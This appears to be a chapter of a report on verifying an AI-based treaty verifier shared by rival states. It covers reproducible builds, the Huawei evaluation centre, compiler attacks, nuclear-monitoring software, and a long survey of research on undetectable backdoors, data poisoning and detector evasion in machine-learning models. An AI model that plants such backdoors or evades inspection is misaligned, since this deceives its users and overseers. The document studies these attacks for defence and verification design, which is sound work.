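A reproducible build solves this problem. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same binary, down to the last bit. Suppose State A writes a program that adds up each data centre's computation, gives State B the source code, and installs the binary on their shared verifier. State B compiles the source code itself. Each state then runs its binary through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. If both fingerprints are 9f3a, the binaries match. If State A has secretly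 added a line that skips its largest site, its fingerprint might be 41c7 instead. (Real fingerprints are much longer, so that two different files are extremely unlikely to share one.)

Honest parties can also get different fingerprints. Some compilers write the current time into the binary, for example, so compiling the same code a minute later changes the fingerprint. Engineers have to remove every such source of variation, or the states will not know whether a mismatch is harmless.

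The centre set itself a slightly easier goal, binary equivalence, which allowed its own binary to differ from Huawei's as long as someone could explain the differences. It first tried in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, so the centre had inspected incomplete code for about its first six years.

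Even with the full code, by mid-2018 the centre and Huawei had managed to build only one of four trial products repeatedly, and no operator could use that version because it depended on other software that British networks did not have. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) attributed this to Huawei's way of building software. The systems that compiled the code contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of the tools could produce different binaries from the same source. The centre had described many of these faults in 2016, but Huawei had rejected its findings.

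The HCSEC Oversight Board's verdict lagged behind the evidence. In 2015, the board judged that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". It repeated that judgment in its *Annual Report 2016* (2016) and again in 2017, according to the summary of its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). By 2017 it already knew about the missing code and the failed builds, but it did not lower its verdict to "limited assurance" until its *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

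| Report | Verdict on the security risks | Matching source code to binaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sufficiently mitigated | First tools developed |
| 2016 | Sufficiently mitigated | Early work promising |
| 2017 | Sufficiently mitigated | Code incomplete, builds not repeatable |
| 2018 | Limited assurance | One of four trial products built repeatedly |
| 2019 | Limited assurance | Other three trial products still unconfirmed |
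| 2020 | Limited assurance | Eight builds matched |

Even in 2020, Huawei was matching builds as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would keep this up.

### Planted flaws and accidental ones

A reproducible build shows that the inspected code is the running code, but that code may still be bad, as Huawei's was. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the centre found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four different releases. An engineer fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find and repair every affected copy. A later version had only six complete copies, but it still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

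The centre also looked at how the software copied data. If a program has reserved space for 100 characters and receives 150, a safe copying function stops at the limit. An unsafe one may write the other 50 over whatever comes next in memory, which can let an attacker take control. Huawei's own rules banned the unsafe functions, but the centre found more than 600 direct uses of one family of them in the software for a single circuit board. Some of the code even redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran an unsafe one, which would mislead anyone reading the source. The oversight board suspected that some developers were deliberately hiding bad code instead of fixing it.

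The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. The code alone could not confirm this, because a missing length check looks the same whether a programmer forgot it or left it out on purpose. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators, and one deliberate flaw among them would not have stood out. In 2019, while fixing a serious set of flaws, Huawei added a command that could switch off some of the product's protections. The NCSC attributed the command to poor procedures, but in a tidier product it might have looked like a backdoor. Chinese intelligence also had little need to plant flaws if it could find and exploit the accidental ones.

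Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* accepted the findings as "vital input" for a $2 billion programme to improve its engineering. The board's report had already described the $2 billion as only a proposed budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified. Two states that commission a shared verifier should probably treat untidy code as a reason to reject the system, even if they have found nothing malicious, because sabotage is harder to detect in untidy code.

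### When the compiler is compromised

If both states use the same compiler and it inserts a backdoor, their fingerprints will match even though both copies contain the backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler could do this without any trace in the source code. The compromised compiler adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords at login. It also inserts all of its malicious code into every new copy of the compiler that it compiles. The attacker can then delete that code from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the compromised compiler will produce another compromised compiler.

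David A. Wheeler's test for this attack, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, independent compiler. Suppose State B can read the source code of State A's compiler but does not trust the binary. State B first compiles that source code with its own compiler. The result will differ from State A's binary, because two compilers rarely produce the same instructions, but it should behave the same way. State B then uses this result to compile the same source code again. If State A's compiler contains no hidden code and its builds are reproducible, the second result will be identical to the binary that State A's compiler produces when it compiles its own source code. Thompson's attack would cause a mismatch unless State B's compiler contained the same hidden code.

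This test suits rivals because they are unlikely to plant the same trick in both compilers. It does not detect a backdoor in the chips or one in the source code, which someone still has to find by reading the code.

### American sanctions and the ban of 2020

The board had published two reports that offered only limited assurance by the time the government completed its review of telecoms suppliers in January 2020. The government still let operators keep using Huawei equipment under restrictions, which included continued inspection. In May the United States tightened its export rules on products that foreign companies make with American technology. On 14 July the British government announced that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December, as IT World Canada reported, and would have to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

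The order of events suggests that the sanctions, not the inspection findings, triggered the ban. The official explanation supports this. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the NCSC was concerned that the American rules would prevent it and the centre from providing enough assurance about some products. The board had no part in the decision to impose the ban.

But the findings help to explain why the sanctions mattered so much. The NCSC had offered even limited assurance only because the centre knew the defects in the existing equipment fairly well. Huawei was now replacing American components, so much of that knowledge would not apply to the new products, and officials did not trust Huawei's engineers to build them well. Inspecting code also could not show whether the Chinese government might one day order Huawei to send a malicious update.

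The sanctions also affected the inspectors. The centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which the United States had put on its trade blacklist in 2019, so the centre had trouble obtaining some of its testing equipment. In November 2020 it moved to a new company that was not on the list. A shared AI verifier could have the same problem if it depended on chips or tools that a third country could withhold.

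### Reproducing a training run

The software that runs an AI model is ordinary code, so two states could build it reproducibly. They would also need attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running. Training is roughly like compilation, with the data and training program as the source and the weights as the binary, but the weights are harder to reproduce because running the same training twice often gives different ones.

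One reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. AI chips do many additions in parallel, and the order can vary between types of chip and sometimes between runs. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each step builds on the last, so tiny differences can grow.

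In an early proposal, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues suggested that developers save the weights at regular intervals during training. A verifier could then repeat selected stretches and check that the results were close, allowing for honest rounding differences. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), by Rui Zhang and colleagues, showed that a cheat could exploit this tolerance to fabricate a training history that passed, with much less computation than real training.

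Later researchers have tried to remove the differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh trained models at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded the rounding decisions that could otherwise differ between chips. This reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had only 117 million weights. *Verde* (2025), by Arasu Arun and colleagues, instead fixes the order of the arithmetic so that different chips give identical results.

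Exact reproduction also lets states settle disputes with little computation. Suppose two states run the same million-step training process and end up with different weights. They compare fingerprints of the weights at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the runs diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Halving the remaining range in this way about 20 times identifies the first step at which the runs differ, and a referee needs to repeat only that step.

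The states still have to pay for training twice. Spot checks cost less but can miss brief tampering. If a developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and tampers with one, a verifier that repeats 50 at random has a 5% chance of catching it. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid repeating the run and could keep the data secret, but it is very slow to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for a model with 10 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

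Training a shared verifier twice may be worth the cost, because it need not be the largest model either state can build. Each state could write its own training program to an agreed specification and run it on its own chips. Matching weights would be strong evidence that neither state's software or hardware had interfered with the training. Diverse double-compiling uses a similar comparison to check compilers. But both states would have to see all the training data, and nobody has yet published an exact reproduction of this kind for a leading model.

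Matching weights would not show that the data were harmless. If State A had slipped in examples that taught the model to overlook its largest site, both training runs would learn from them. Reading the data would take much more work than reading a program's source code, and it might not be enough. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a model with a fondness for owls could pass it on to another model through lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. This is similar to Thompson's attack, because developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote. The effect did not appear when the two models had started from different base models, so the states could reduce this risk by using text from an older model unrelated to the one they were training.

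## Machine learning in nuclear safeguards and test-ban monitoring

International nuclear monitors already use machine learning, mainly to sort evidence that people then judge. How well their instruments sort evidence can affect whether states reach an agreement. In early 1963, while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Washington wanted inspections because seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. But inspectors could also have spied. The two sides disagreed about procedures and wording too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

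Suppose that 100 tremors a year in the Soviet Union could have been earthquakes or explosions, and that one was a secret test. Three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have had a 3% chance of reaching the right one, and seven a 7% chance. If better instruments had reduced the doubtful tremors to ten, three inspections would have had a 30% chance, so better instruments would have helped Washington far more than the four extra inspections it was demanding.

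No instrument could have settled how much doubt was acceptable, and Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. Opponents of a ban could also point out that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the test, and insist that any remaining chance of cheating was too high.

### From sensors to analysts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground tests. It will not enter into force until all 44 states on a special list ratify it, but its preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network. By the end of 2025 the organisation had certified 293 of 321 planned stations and 14 of 16 laboratories, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the ocean, or sound in the air too low for people to hear. Others collect radioactive particles and gases, which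 can show that an explosion was nuclear.

The stations that record vibrations and sound send their data to Vienna almost immediately. Software marks each moment when a signal rises sharply above the background, then works out which detections came from the same event. It produces a first list of events after about an hour and a fuller one after about six. Human analysts then correct the times, delete false events, separate events the software merged, and add any it missed.

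Matching detections to events is difficult because the stations record many thousands of detections a day, and as many as 90% of them are false, according to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013). The automatic method then in use, Global Association, missed nearly a third of the seismic events in the relevant range of sizes, and about half of the events it reported had never happened.

### How NET-VISA works

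NET-VISA is a Bayesian program that looks for the set of events that best explains the detections. It starts with the probability of an event at each place and adjusts this according to the evidence. The evidence includes stations that recorded nothing, which the older method ignored when locating events.

Suppose the odds that an event happened at a certain place and minute start at 1 to 1,000. Three stations have detections at the right times, and each detection is 30 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not. The odds rise to 27 to 1 in favour (30 × 30 × 30 ÷ 1,000). But a fourth station, which would detect such an event nine times out of ten, recorded nothing, so the odds fall to 2.7 to 1. If a fifth station with the same sensitivity also recorded nothing, the odds would fall to about 1 to 4, and the program would discard the event.

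In a test on seven days of data not used in its training, NET-VISA missed about 13 of every 100 real events, 60% fewer than the 33 missed by the older method, without reporting more false ones. Arora and colleagues treated the analysts' final list as correct. This may have understated NET-VISA's accuracy, because other earthquake catalogues confirmed some events that it had found and the analysts had missed.

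The starting odds matter a great deal for a test ban. In the published model, 99.9% of the probability follows the pattern of past seismic events, and 0.1% is spread evenly over the globe to allow for explosions and other events in unexpected places. A test far from any earthquake zone therefore needs stronger signals to get onto the list. If the odds in the example had started at 1 to 100,000, the same three detections would have left them at about 1 to 4, before counting the silent stations. A state planning a secret test could exploit this. But a suspicious state could also see the 0.1%, argue that it was too low, and repeat the calculation with a higher figure, which nobody can do with a single weight in a large neural network.

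Member states were slow to adopt NET-VISA. Development began in 2009, and the program had been running continuously at the Vienna data centre since June 2012, as Arora told a CTBTO conference. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) described it as the proposed replacement for Global Association, and analysts used the results of both from 2018. In 2025 a working group of member states approved NET-VISA's list as the analysts' starting point. The changeover may not be complete, since *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) and *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) still describe Global Association as the source of that list. Seismologists also use neural networks to find signals in raw recordings, but none appears to have reached the same stage at the CTBTO. If two rival states took 16 years to approve an AI verifier, it would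 be badly out of date before they used it.

Analysts revise the automatic list of events. Only about 60% of the events in their final bulletin start from it, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, and they find the rest in other ways, including with other software. The number of analysts limits how many events the bulletin can cover, so more sensitive software would not help much if it produced more small events than they had time to review.

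### Why member states need not trust the software

Member states, rather than NET-VISA or the CTBTO, decide whether a state has broken the treaty. The CTBTO sends them both the raw data and its own analysis. A government that distrusts NET-VISA can run the same recordings through its own software, which protects it better than a right to inspect NET-VISA's code would. If someone planted a backdoor that removed an event from the CTBTO's list of events, other governments would still have the recordings of it. The state that carried out the test could not easily prevent it from being recorded, because the vibrations would also reach stations in other countries.

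Openness also makes it less important who writes the software. CTBTO reports that the United States has provided a new program for the analysts' screens and that 25 national data centres helped test it. Norway has also contributed software. Rivals of the United States can more easily tolerate American code in Vienna when they can check the results without using it.

These benefits go mainly to states that have seismologists. States without them receive the data but rely on others to interpret them. The CTBTO offers training and free software to narrow the gap, and 17 states have set up or revived a national data centre since 2022.

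Two states that agreed to cap AI training could not simply copy this arrangement, because their data centres' logs, unlike seismic recordings, would have to stay secret. They could more easily copy the technical preparation, which can begin well before a political agreement. According to Daley, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test-ban treaty's monitoring system.

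### Machine learning at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and uses seals and cameras that run all the time, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

Footage from safeguards cameras suits machine learning because most of it shows nothing of interest. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces about 105,000 a year. If a neural network trained to recognise spent-fuel containers flagged every container and 1% of the harmless pictures, a reviewer would have little more than 1,000 to check. Missed containers are more worrying than false alarms. If a container appears in three pictures and the network has a 10% chance of missing it in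 each, it will miss all three only once in 1,000 cases, provided the errors are independent. But if the host state has found a cover that fools the network, the network may miss the container in all three pictures every time.

Satellite images have become central to nuclear monitoring, but inspectors want better systems, Wall reports in *Debrief*. The IAEA also compares radar images taken on different dates to look for undeclared activity, according to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025).

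Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in October 2025 that it also uses AI to filter and order scientific publications, industrial data and other open information. He stressed that inspectors cross-check the evidence and draw the conclusions themselves. Both remarks come from Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of the meeting.

That rule is better at preventing false alarms than misses. Suppose the software ranks 10,000 documents about a country and the inspectors have time to read 200. They can investigate and dismiss a misleading document near the top, but they will never see the crucial document if it is ranked 5,000th. Reading another 100 documents at random from the rest would give them only about a 1% chance of finding it, but might reveal whether the software regularly gave low ranks to relevant documents about one country.

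Uneven information can also bias an AI system's results. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has no inspection system, but its members are supposed to report on their activities each year. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that 113 states had submitted reports and 74 of them had kept theirs restricted. An AI system trained only on the public reports would scrutinise the 39 most open states and have little information about the others. The article predicts that governments will reject "black box" judgements and ask who would run the system. It recommends a voluntary one-year trial in which the AI would only suggest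 questions, and any state it flagged would receive the reasons and have time to reply.

### The dispute over Palantir's software in Iran

Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, has also supplied the IAEA. *Palantir's Shadow War on Iran* (ScheerPost, 2025), a commentary hostile to the company, quotes a Bloomberg report that Palantir's Mosaic software helped the agency to "plan and justify unscheduled probes" in Iran. Mosaic handled about 400 million "digital objects" from around the world, including satellite photographs and social media posts. It also processed documents that Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, had stolen from Tehran.

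Ali Vaez, who leads the International Crisis Group's work on Iran, told Bloomberg that the stolen documents worried him because Mossad "prides itself on deception". He warned that even a little false information could trigger a burst of unnecessary inspections and wreck an agreement that had taken years to reach. False information could do this even if the software had no bias or backdoor. It could also do so without Palantir, since Baker notes that inspectors looking for secret sites have long received tips from national intelligence agencies.

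Iranian officials and Western commentators have made much more serious allegations. An article published by the Ron Paul Institute claimed that Mosaic had shaped the IAEA's report of 31 May 2025, which came shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. It also claimed that the software inferred "hostile intent" from indirect signs such as patterns of behaviour. On 12 June Iran released documents that it said showed Grossi sharing Mosaic's results with Israel. Byline Times (2026) accused Palantir of a conflict of interest because the company also provided targeting for military operations against Iran, and because two of its founders had publicly argued that war with Iran was inevitable.

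There appears to be no public evidence that Mosaic changed any of the IAEA's findings or that Palantir influenced them. In October 2025 Grossi rejected the idea that the agency blindly followed "some mysterious AI platform". But according to Citizen Portal's summary, he denied that Mosaic replaced inspections, which is compatible with Bloomberg's account that the software helped to plan them.

Crypto AG's customers trusted a supplier whose owners were secretly working against them. Palantir's military work is public, so Iran had reason to be suspicious from the start, whether or not the company did anything wrong. The IAEA would find it hard to prove its innocence because it cannot share all the material that Mosaic processed with Iran, the way the CTBTO shares its recordings. Some of it came from Iran's enemies and could expose their sources. A government that wants to obstruct inspectors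 can therefore use the supplier as an excuse, as Iraq used the spying at UNSCOM.

The agency could reduce the problem by choosing suppliers that do no military work for either side, though few companies with the necessary skills may qualify. It could also record the evidence behind each inspection request, so that reviewers accepted by both sides could judge the request without relying on the software's ranking. The reviewers would still not know which sites the software had failed to flag.

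### Monitoring nuclear forces from space

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Axios reported that day that the two countries might keep observing its main limits, but did not say whether anyone would verify this. Russia had stopped admitting inspectors in 2022. In a report for the Federation three months before the treaty expired, Morić and Korda proposed that satellites take over the inspectors' work, with each country deliberately making its weapons visible from above.

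Under the proposal, the inspecting state would choose a missile silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed. The host would also remove a missile's nose cover so that the other side could count the cones underneath. A satellite could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so the count would give only the maximum number of warheads. The two countries would also paint codes on their bombers. Radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud, would photograph the airfields, and AI software would count the bombers and identify their types. Once the sky cleared, optical satellites would read the codes. Morić and Korda illustrate the method with radar images of a Russian air base, in which software picked out and classified aeroplanes and helicopters.

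Radar can also reveal very small changes in the ground. The host could lay metal chains across the roads to a warhead store. Wind would not move the chains and emergency vehicles could still drive over them, but any lorry that crossed them would shift them. AI software would compare successive radar images and alert the inspectors to a change.

Each of the two countries could analyse the images with its own AI system, so they would not have to share one. They could also use commercial images, which an accuser can publish without revealing what its spy satellites can do.

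Satellites have done much of this work before. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the unratified SALT II treaty until 1986 without on-site inspections. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US government still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. But Morić and Korda concede that satellites would at first be less likely than inspectors to catch a violation, and that a state could move a few warheads unseen. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass over more often than that to be sure of seeing it. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, a number that Morić and Korda call "neither sacred nor immutable". Like the three and seven inspections a year proposed in the 1963 test-ban talks, it reflected how much uncertainty the negotiators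 would accept.

The proposal may not satisfy Washington. CSIS's *A New Era* reports that when the treaty expired, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" and accused Russia of grossly violating the old one. A government that believes its rival cheated despite inspections may be reluctant to accept a treaty without them.

The AI software could also make mistakes its users don't expect. Sara Al-Sayed, a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is studying how biased training data might distort the interpretation of images of nuclear forces (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Sara Al-Sayed*). For example, software that had seen few decoys in training might count an inflatable bomber as a real one.

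Daley raises a broader objection to the hope that satellites and automated analysis will let states verify more while intruding less. The same analysis can reveal things unrelated to compliance, and a state that stores the data can study them again later with better tools. Daley is writing about AI agreements, but the objection applies to nuclear weapons too. Russia and China put some missiles on mobile launchers so that an enemy cannot easily find and destroy them. Years of images showing when the launchers leave their bases and which roads they take might help an enemy do that. Morić and Korda would let a host remove a launcher's markings before it went on patrol, which would make each launcher harder to follow but not hide the pattern of departures.

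## Undetectable backdoors in machine learning models

The CTBTO's member states can check its findings against shared data, but two states that feed secret records into a shared AI verifier have no such data, so they have to determine whether the model itself can be trusted. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that for certain models no inspection can determine this. Each proof covers only particular models, inspectors and ways of planting a backdoor, so the proofs do not show that a state can never trust a model its rival trained.

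### Black-box and white-box undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company may have planted a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. Only someone with the company's secret key can work out which details to change. Under a treaty, the state that trained the verifier would also write some of the records the verifier reads, so it could use such a backdoor to hide a violation by changing a few seemingly unimportant digits.

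Suppose an inspector receives a model that is either honestly trained or backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector without the key can do noticeably better than guessing which it is. "Efficient" means that the inspector's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes searches that would take billions of years. With black-box access, the inspector can only query the model, while white-box access also provides its full description, including the weights. Undetectability under either kind of access covers every efficient method of inspection, including those nobody has invented yet.

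Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a trainer can give any model a backdoor that inspectors cannot detect by querying the model. Such inspectors could not find even one input on which the altered model and the original gave different answers. The proof assumes, as online banking does, that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that the holder of a secret key can sign messages with signatures that anyone can check and nobody else can forge. The theorem does not apply to inspectors who can read the model's weights or code.

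This backdoor would suit a treaty cheat better than the flaw in Crypto AG's machines, which any sufficiently skilled codebreaker could exploit. Even someone who obtained several doctored records, and knew they were doctored, could not produce a new one. This kind of backdoor can also survive a little more training of the model.

The white-box theorem in the same paper covers far fewer models. It applies to two kinds of simple network with one layer of weights that the trainer draws at random instead of learning from data. The trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and cheats only by choosing numbers that are supposed to be random. An efficient inspector who sees the weights, the data and even those numbers cannot detect the backdoor. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including lattice problems whose difficulty some newer encryption methods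 also rely on.

An undetectable backdoor may give its key holder no advantage over others. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that in one of the two white-box constructions, someone without the key can produce misleading inputs more effectively than the key holder.

### Deep networks and unlimited computing power

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved a white-box theorem for networks with many layers. It holds even against inspectors with unlimited computing power, and it relies on total variation distance. This is the largest difference that any test of a finished model can achieve between the chance of raising an alarm when the model has a backdoor and the chance when it has no backdoor.

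Suppose the distance is 0.01, and half of the models that reach an inspector are backdoored. A test that flags 30% of honest models can flag at most 31% of backdoored ones. It therefore classifies 70% of the honest models and at most 31% of the backdoored ones correctly, for an average of at most 50.5%. No test can beat that average, and tossing a coin would score 50%.

The limit applies to tests of a single model. If an inspector could test 10,000 models that the same dishonest trainer had produced independently, the test would raise about 3,100 alarms instead of 3,000, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But two states that commission a verifier will have only one or a few models.

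Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor, because honest models have the same weakness. Every network of the kind the theorem covers contains pairs of different inputs that produce almost identical outputs. Finding such a pair would ordinarily take impossibly long, but the dishonest trainer knows a secret pattern that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. The inspector could find a pattern like this in an honest model too, so finding one would not show that the trainer knew about it.

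A state with the secret pattern could alter the numbers in a record without changing the verdict. Unlike the company in the loan example, it could not choose the verdict. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could gain stronger kinds of control.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, that training never changes. It compresses the input into a shorter list of numbers.
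- The later layers neither magnify small differences enormously nor erase large ones, which rules out any further compression.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The theorem does not apply to today's language models because they meet only its condition on inputs. They meet that one because they receive text as a series of numbered word fragments. Their first layer turns each fragment into a long list of numbers that training has adjusted, so the layer is neither random nor compressing. Later layers repeatedly rescale their numbers to a standard size, which removes the difference between a list of numbers and its double.

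Even a network that meets all three conditions may hide the backdoor poorly. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the distance is the square root of the ratio of the first layer's outputs to its inputs, so a distance of 0.01 would require about 10,000 inputs for every output. Bogdanov and colleagues compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers in a demonstration with pictures of clothing, for which the same rough formula gives 0.57. A distance that large would make it much easier for a test to succeed, though they did not calculate the actual distance. They also describe a quick test that comes close to the theoretical limit. It adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, and the total is slightly lower, on average, in a backdoored model.

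Other researchers have worked on models closer to those in common use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to already trained image classifiers, though only against efficient inspectors. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues have a theorem that covers language models, but it depends on scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn how it works, and the methods for doing this are still impractical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the honest versions of Kalavasis's models would also have to contain scrambled programs. Two states could therefore refuse any verifier built that way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) mentions a backdoor for transformers, the design behind most language models, that no efficient inspector can trigger without the key, even with the weights. But the inspector might still be able to tell that the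 model contains a backdoor.

### Can a state trust a model its rival trained?

The claim that a state can never trust a verifier built by its rival rests on three premises: the rival can plant a backdoor that no inspection will find, the rival can trigger it once the verifier is in use, and the state has no protection except inspection.

A state's ability to detect a backdoor depends on its access to the model. If the state can only query the model, the black-box theorem applies, and no feasible amount of testing can rule out a backdoor. If the state also has the weights, there is no known practical way for an attacker to make a backdoor in an ordinary language model provably undetectable. This is a good reason to demand the weights, but nobody has proved that inspectors can find every backdoor in such models, and the available tools are easy to evade. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger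 Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors by reading the weights of small language models, but the method failed against an attacker who had trained the model to defeat it.

Triggering the backdoor would often be easy because the host supplies the records. The two states could make it harder by having a short, readable program put every record into a standard format and round the figures before the model received them. Rounding loan amounts to the nearest thousand, for example, would erase a trigger in the last two digits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed a similar defence, which adds random noise to each input. It works only if the defender knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are. A trainer who knows the defence in advance can design a trigger that survives it, and enough noise to destroy every trigger might make the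 model useless. The states would therefore do better to choose the rounding rule after training, although the rival could still guess it.

A state has protections other than inspection, and the argument is weakest where it assumes otherwise. A small trusted program can check some of a model's findings, whoever trained the model. The states can also limit how a rival could plant a backdoor, remove some backdoors without finding them, or train the model together. The original claim holds only in a weaker form, that a state should not rely on inspection alone. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues make an only slightly stronger claim, that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer faces a risk that "must be assumed". A state can assume that risk and still use the model, much as Britain used Huawei's equipment for years.

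### The limits of poisoned data

A rival that does not control the training may still supply some of the data. Each training example has a label, which is meant to be the correct answer. The rival can "poison" the data by adding examples that contain a trigger and have the wrong label. In the treaty example, these might be records of violations that contain a certain string of characters and are labeled "cap kept". In October 2026, Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through such labels cannot have the protection that a secret key gives.

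To plant the backdoor, the attacker has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers, which the model can learn only from the labelled examples. If those examples are enough to teach the rule, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers too. The attacker therefore can't use a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one set of tests, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. The attacker's models learned to tell new triggers from harmless lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In another set, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than chance. The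 attacker's models had memorised many of the triggers in their training data but could not recognise new ones.

This defence requires the model's weights, knowledge of how the attacker trained it, and access to all its inputs, including any standing instructions. It also requires as many labelled examples as the attacker used, showing which inputs trigger the backdoor and which do not. A state is unlikely to have those examples before its rival first uses the backdoor, and a rival that needs to cheat only once may never provide more than one.

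The defender can sometimes generate examples by searching the model for inputs that produce the malicious answer. In Kaneko's experiments, this worked as well as having the attacker's own labels when the trigger consisted of one or two phrases. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten the method mostly failed. The search also started from the exact malicious answer, which a real defender might not know. The theorem concerns only whether a defender can learn the trigger rule, so it does not guarantee that anyone will notice the backdoor or be able to remove it.

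Kaneko's theorem does not rule out other ways of planting a backdoor. A rival could design the training inputs themselves around a secret key, tamper with the random numbers, or write the backdoor directly into the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a user might remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The user asks the model several random questions and uses the replies to work out the answer to the question that matters, rather than relying on the model's direct answer to it.

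One example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers and starts again from zero after reaching a limit, as a clock does. If the numbers run from 0 to 99, then 37 + 85 gives 22. Suppose the program answers a random 15% of questions wrongly, and a user wants to know 37 + 85. The user picks a random number, say 50, and asks for 37 + 50, which is 87, and 85 − 50, which is 35. The user then asks for 87 + 35 and gets 22, because the 50 cancels out. Each of the three answers has an 85% chance of being right, so all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

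Although that looks worse than asking directly, the indirect method will still usually give the right answer if 37 + 85 is one of the questions the program gets wrong, when asking directly would fail every time. The user can also repeat the method with new random numbers and take a majority vote. The majority is right about 99% of the time with 101 repetitions, and more than 99.99% of the time with 301.

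An attacker would choose where to put the errors rather than scatter them at random. It could corrupt every sum that begins with 37, which would spoil the user's first question whatever random number the user picked. The methods that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed for machine learning avoid this by choosing questions that each look, taken alone, like a random draw from all possible questions. An attacker cannot corrupt the answers to many possible questions without making the model noticeably inaccurate, and the user can check its accuracy on random samples beforehand.

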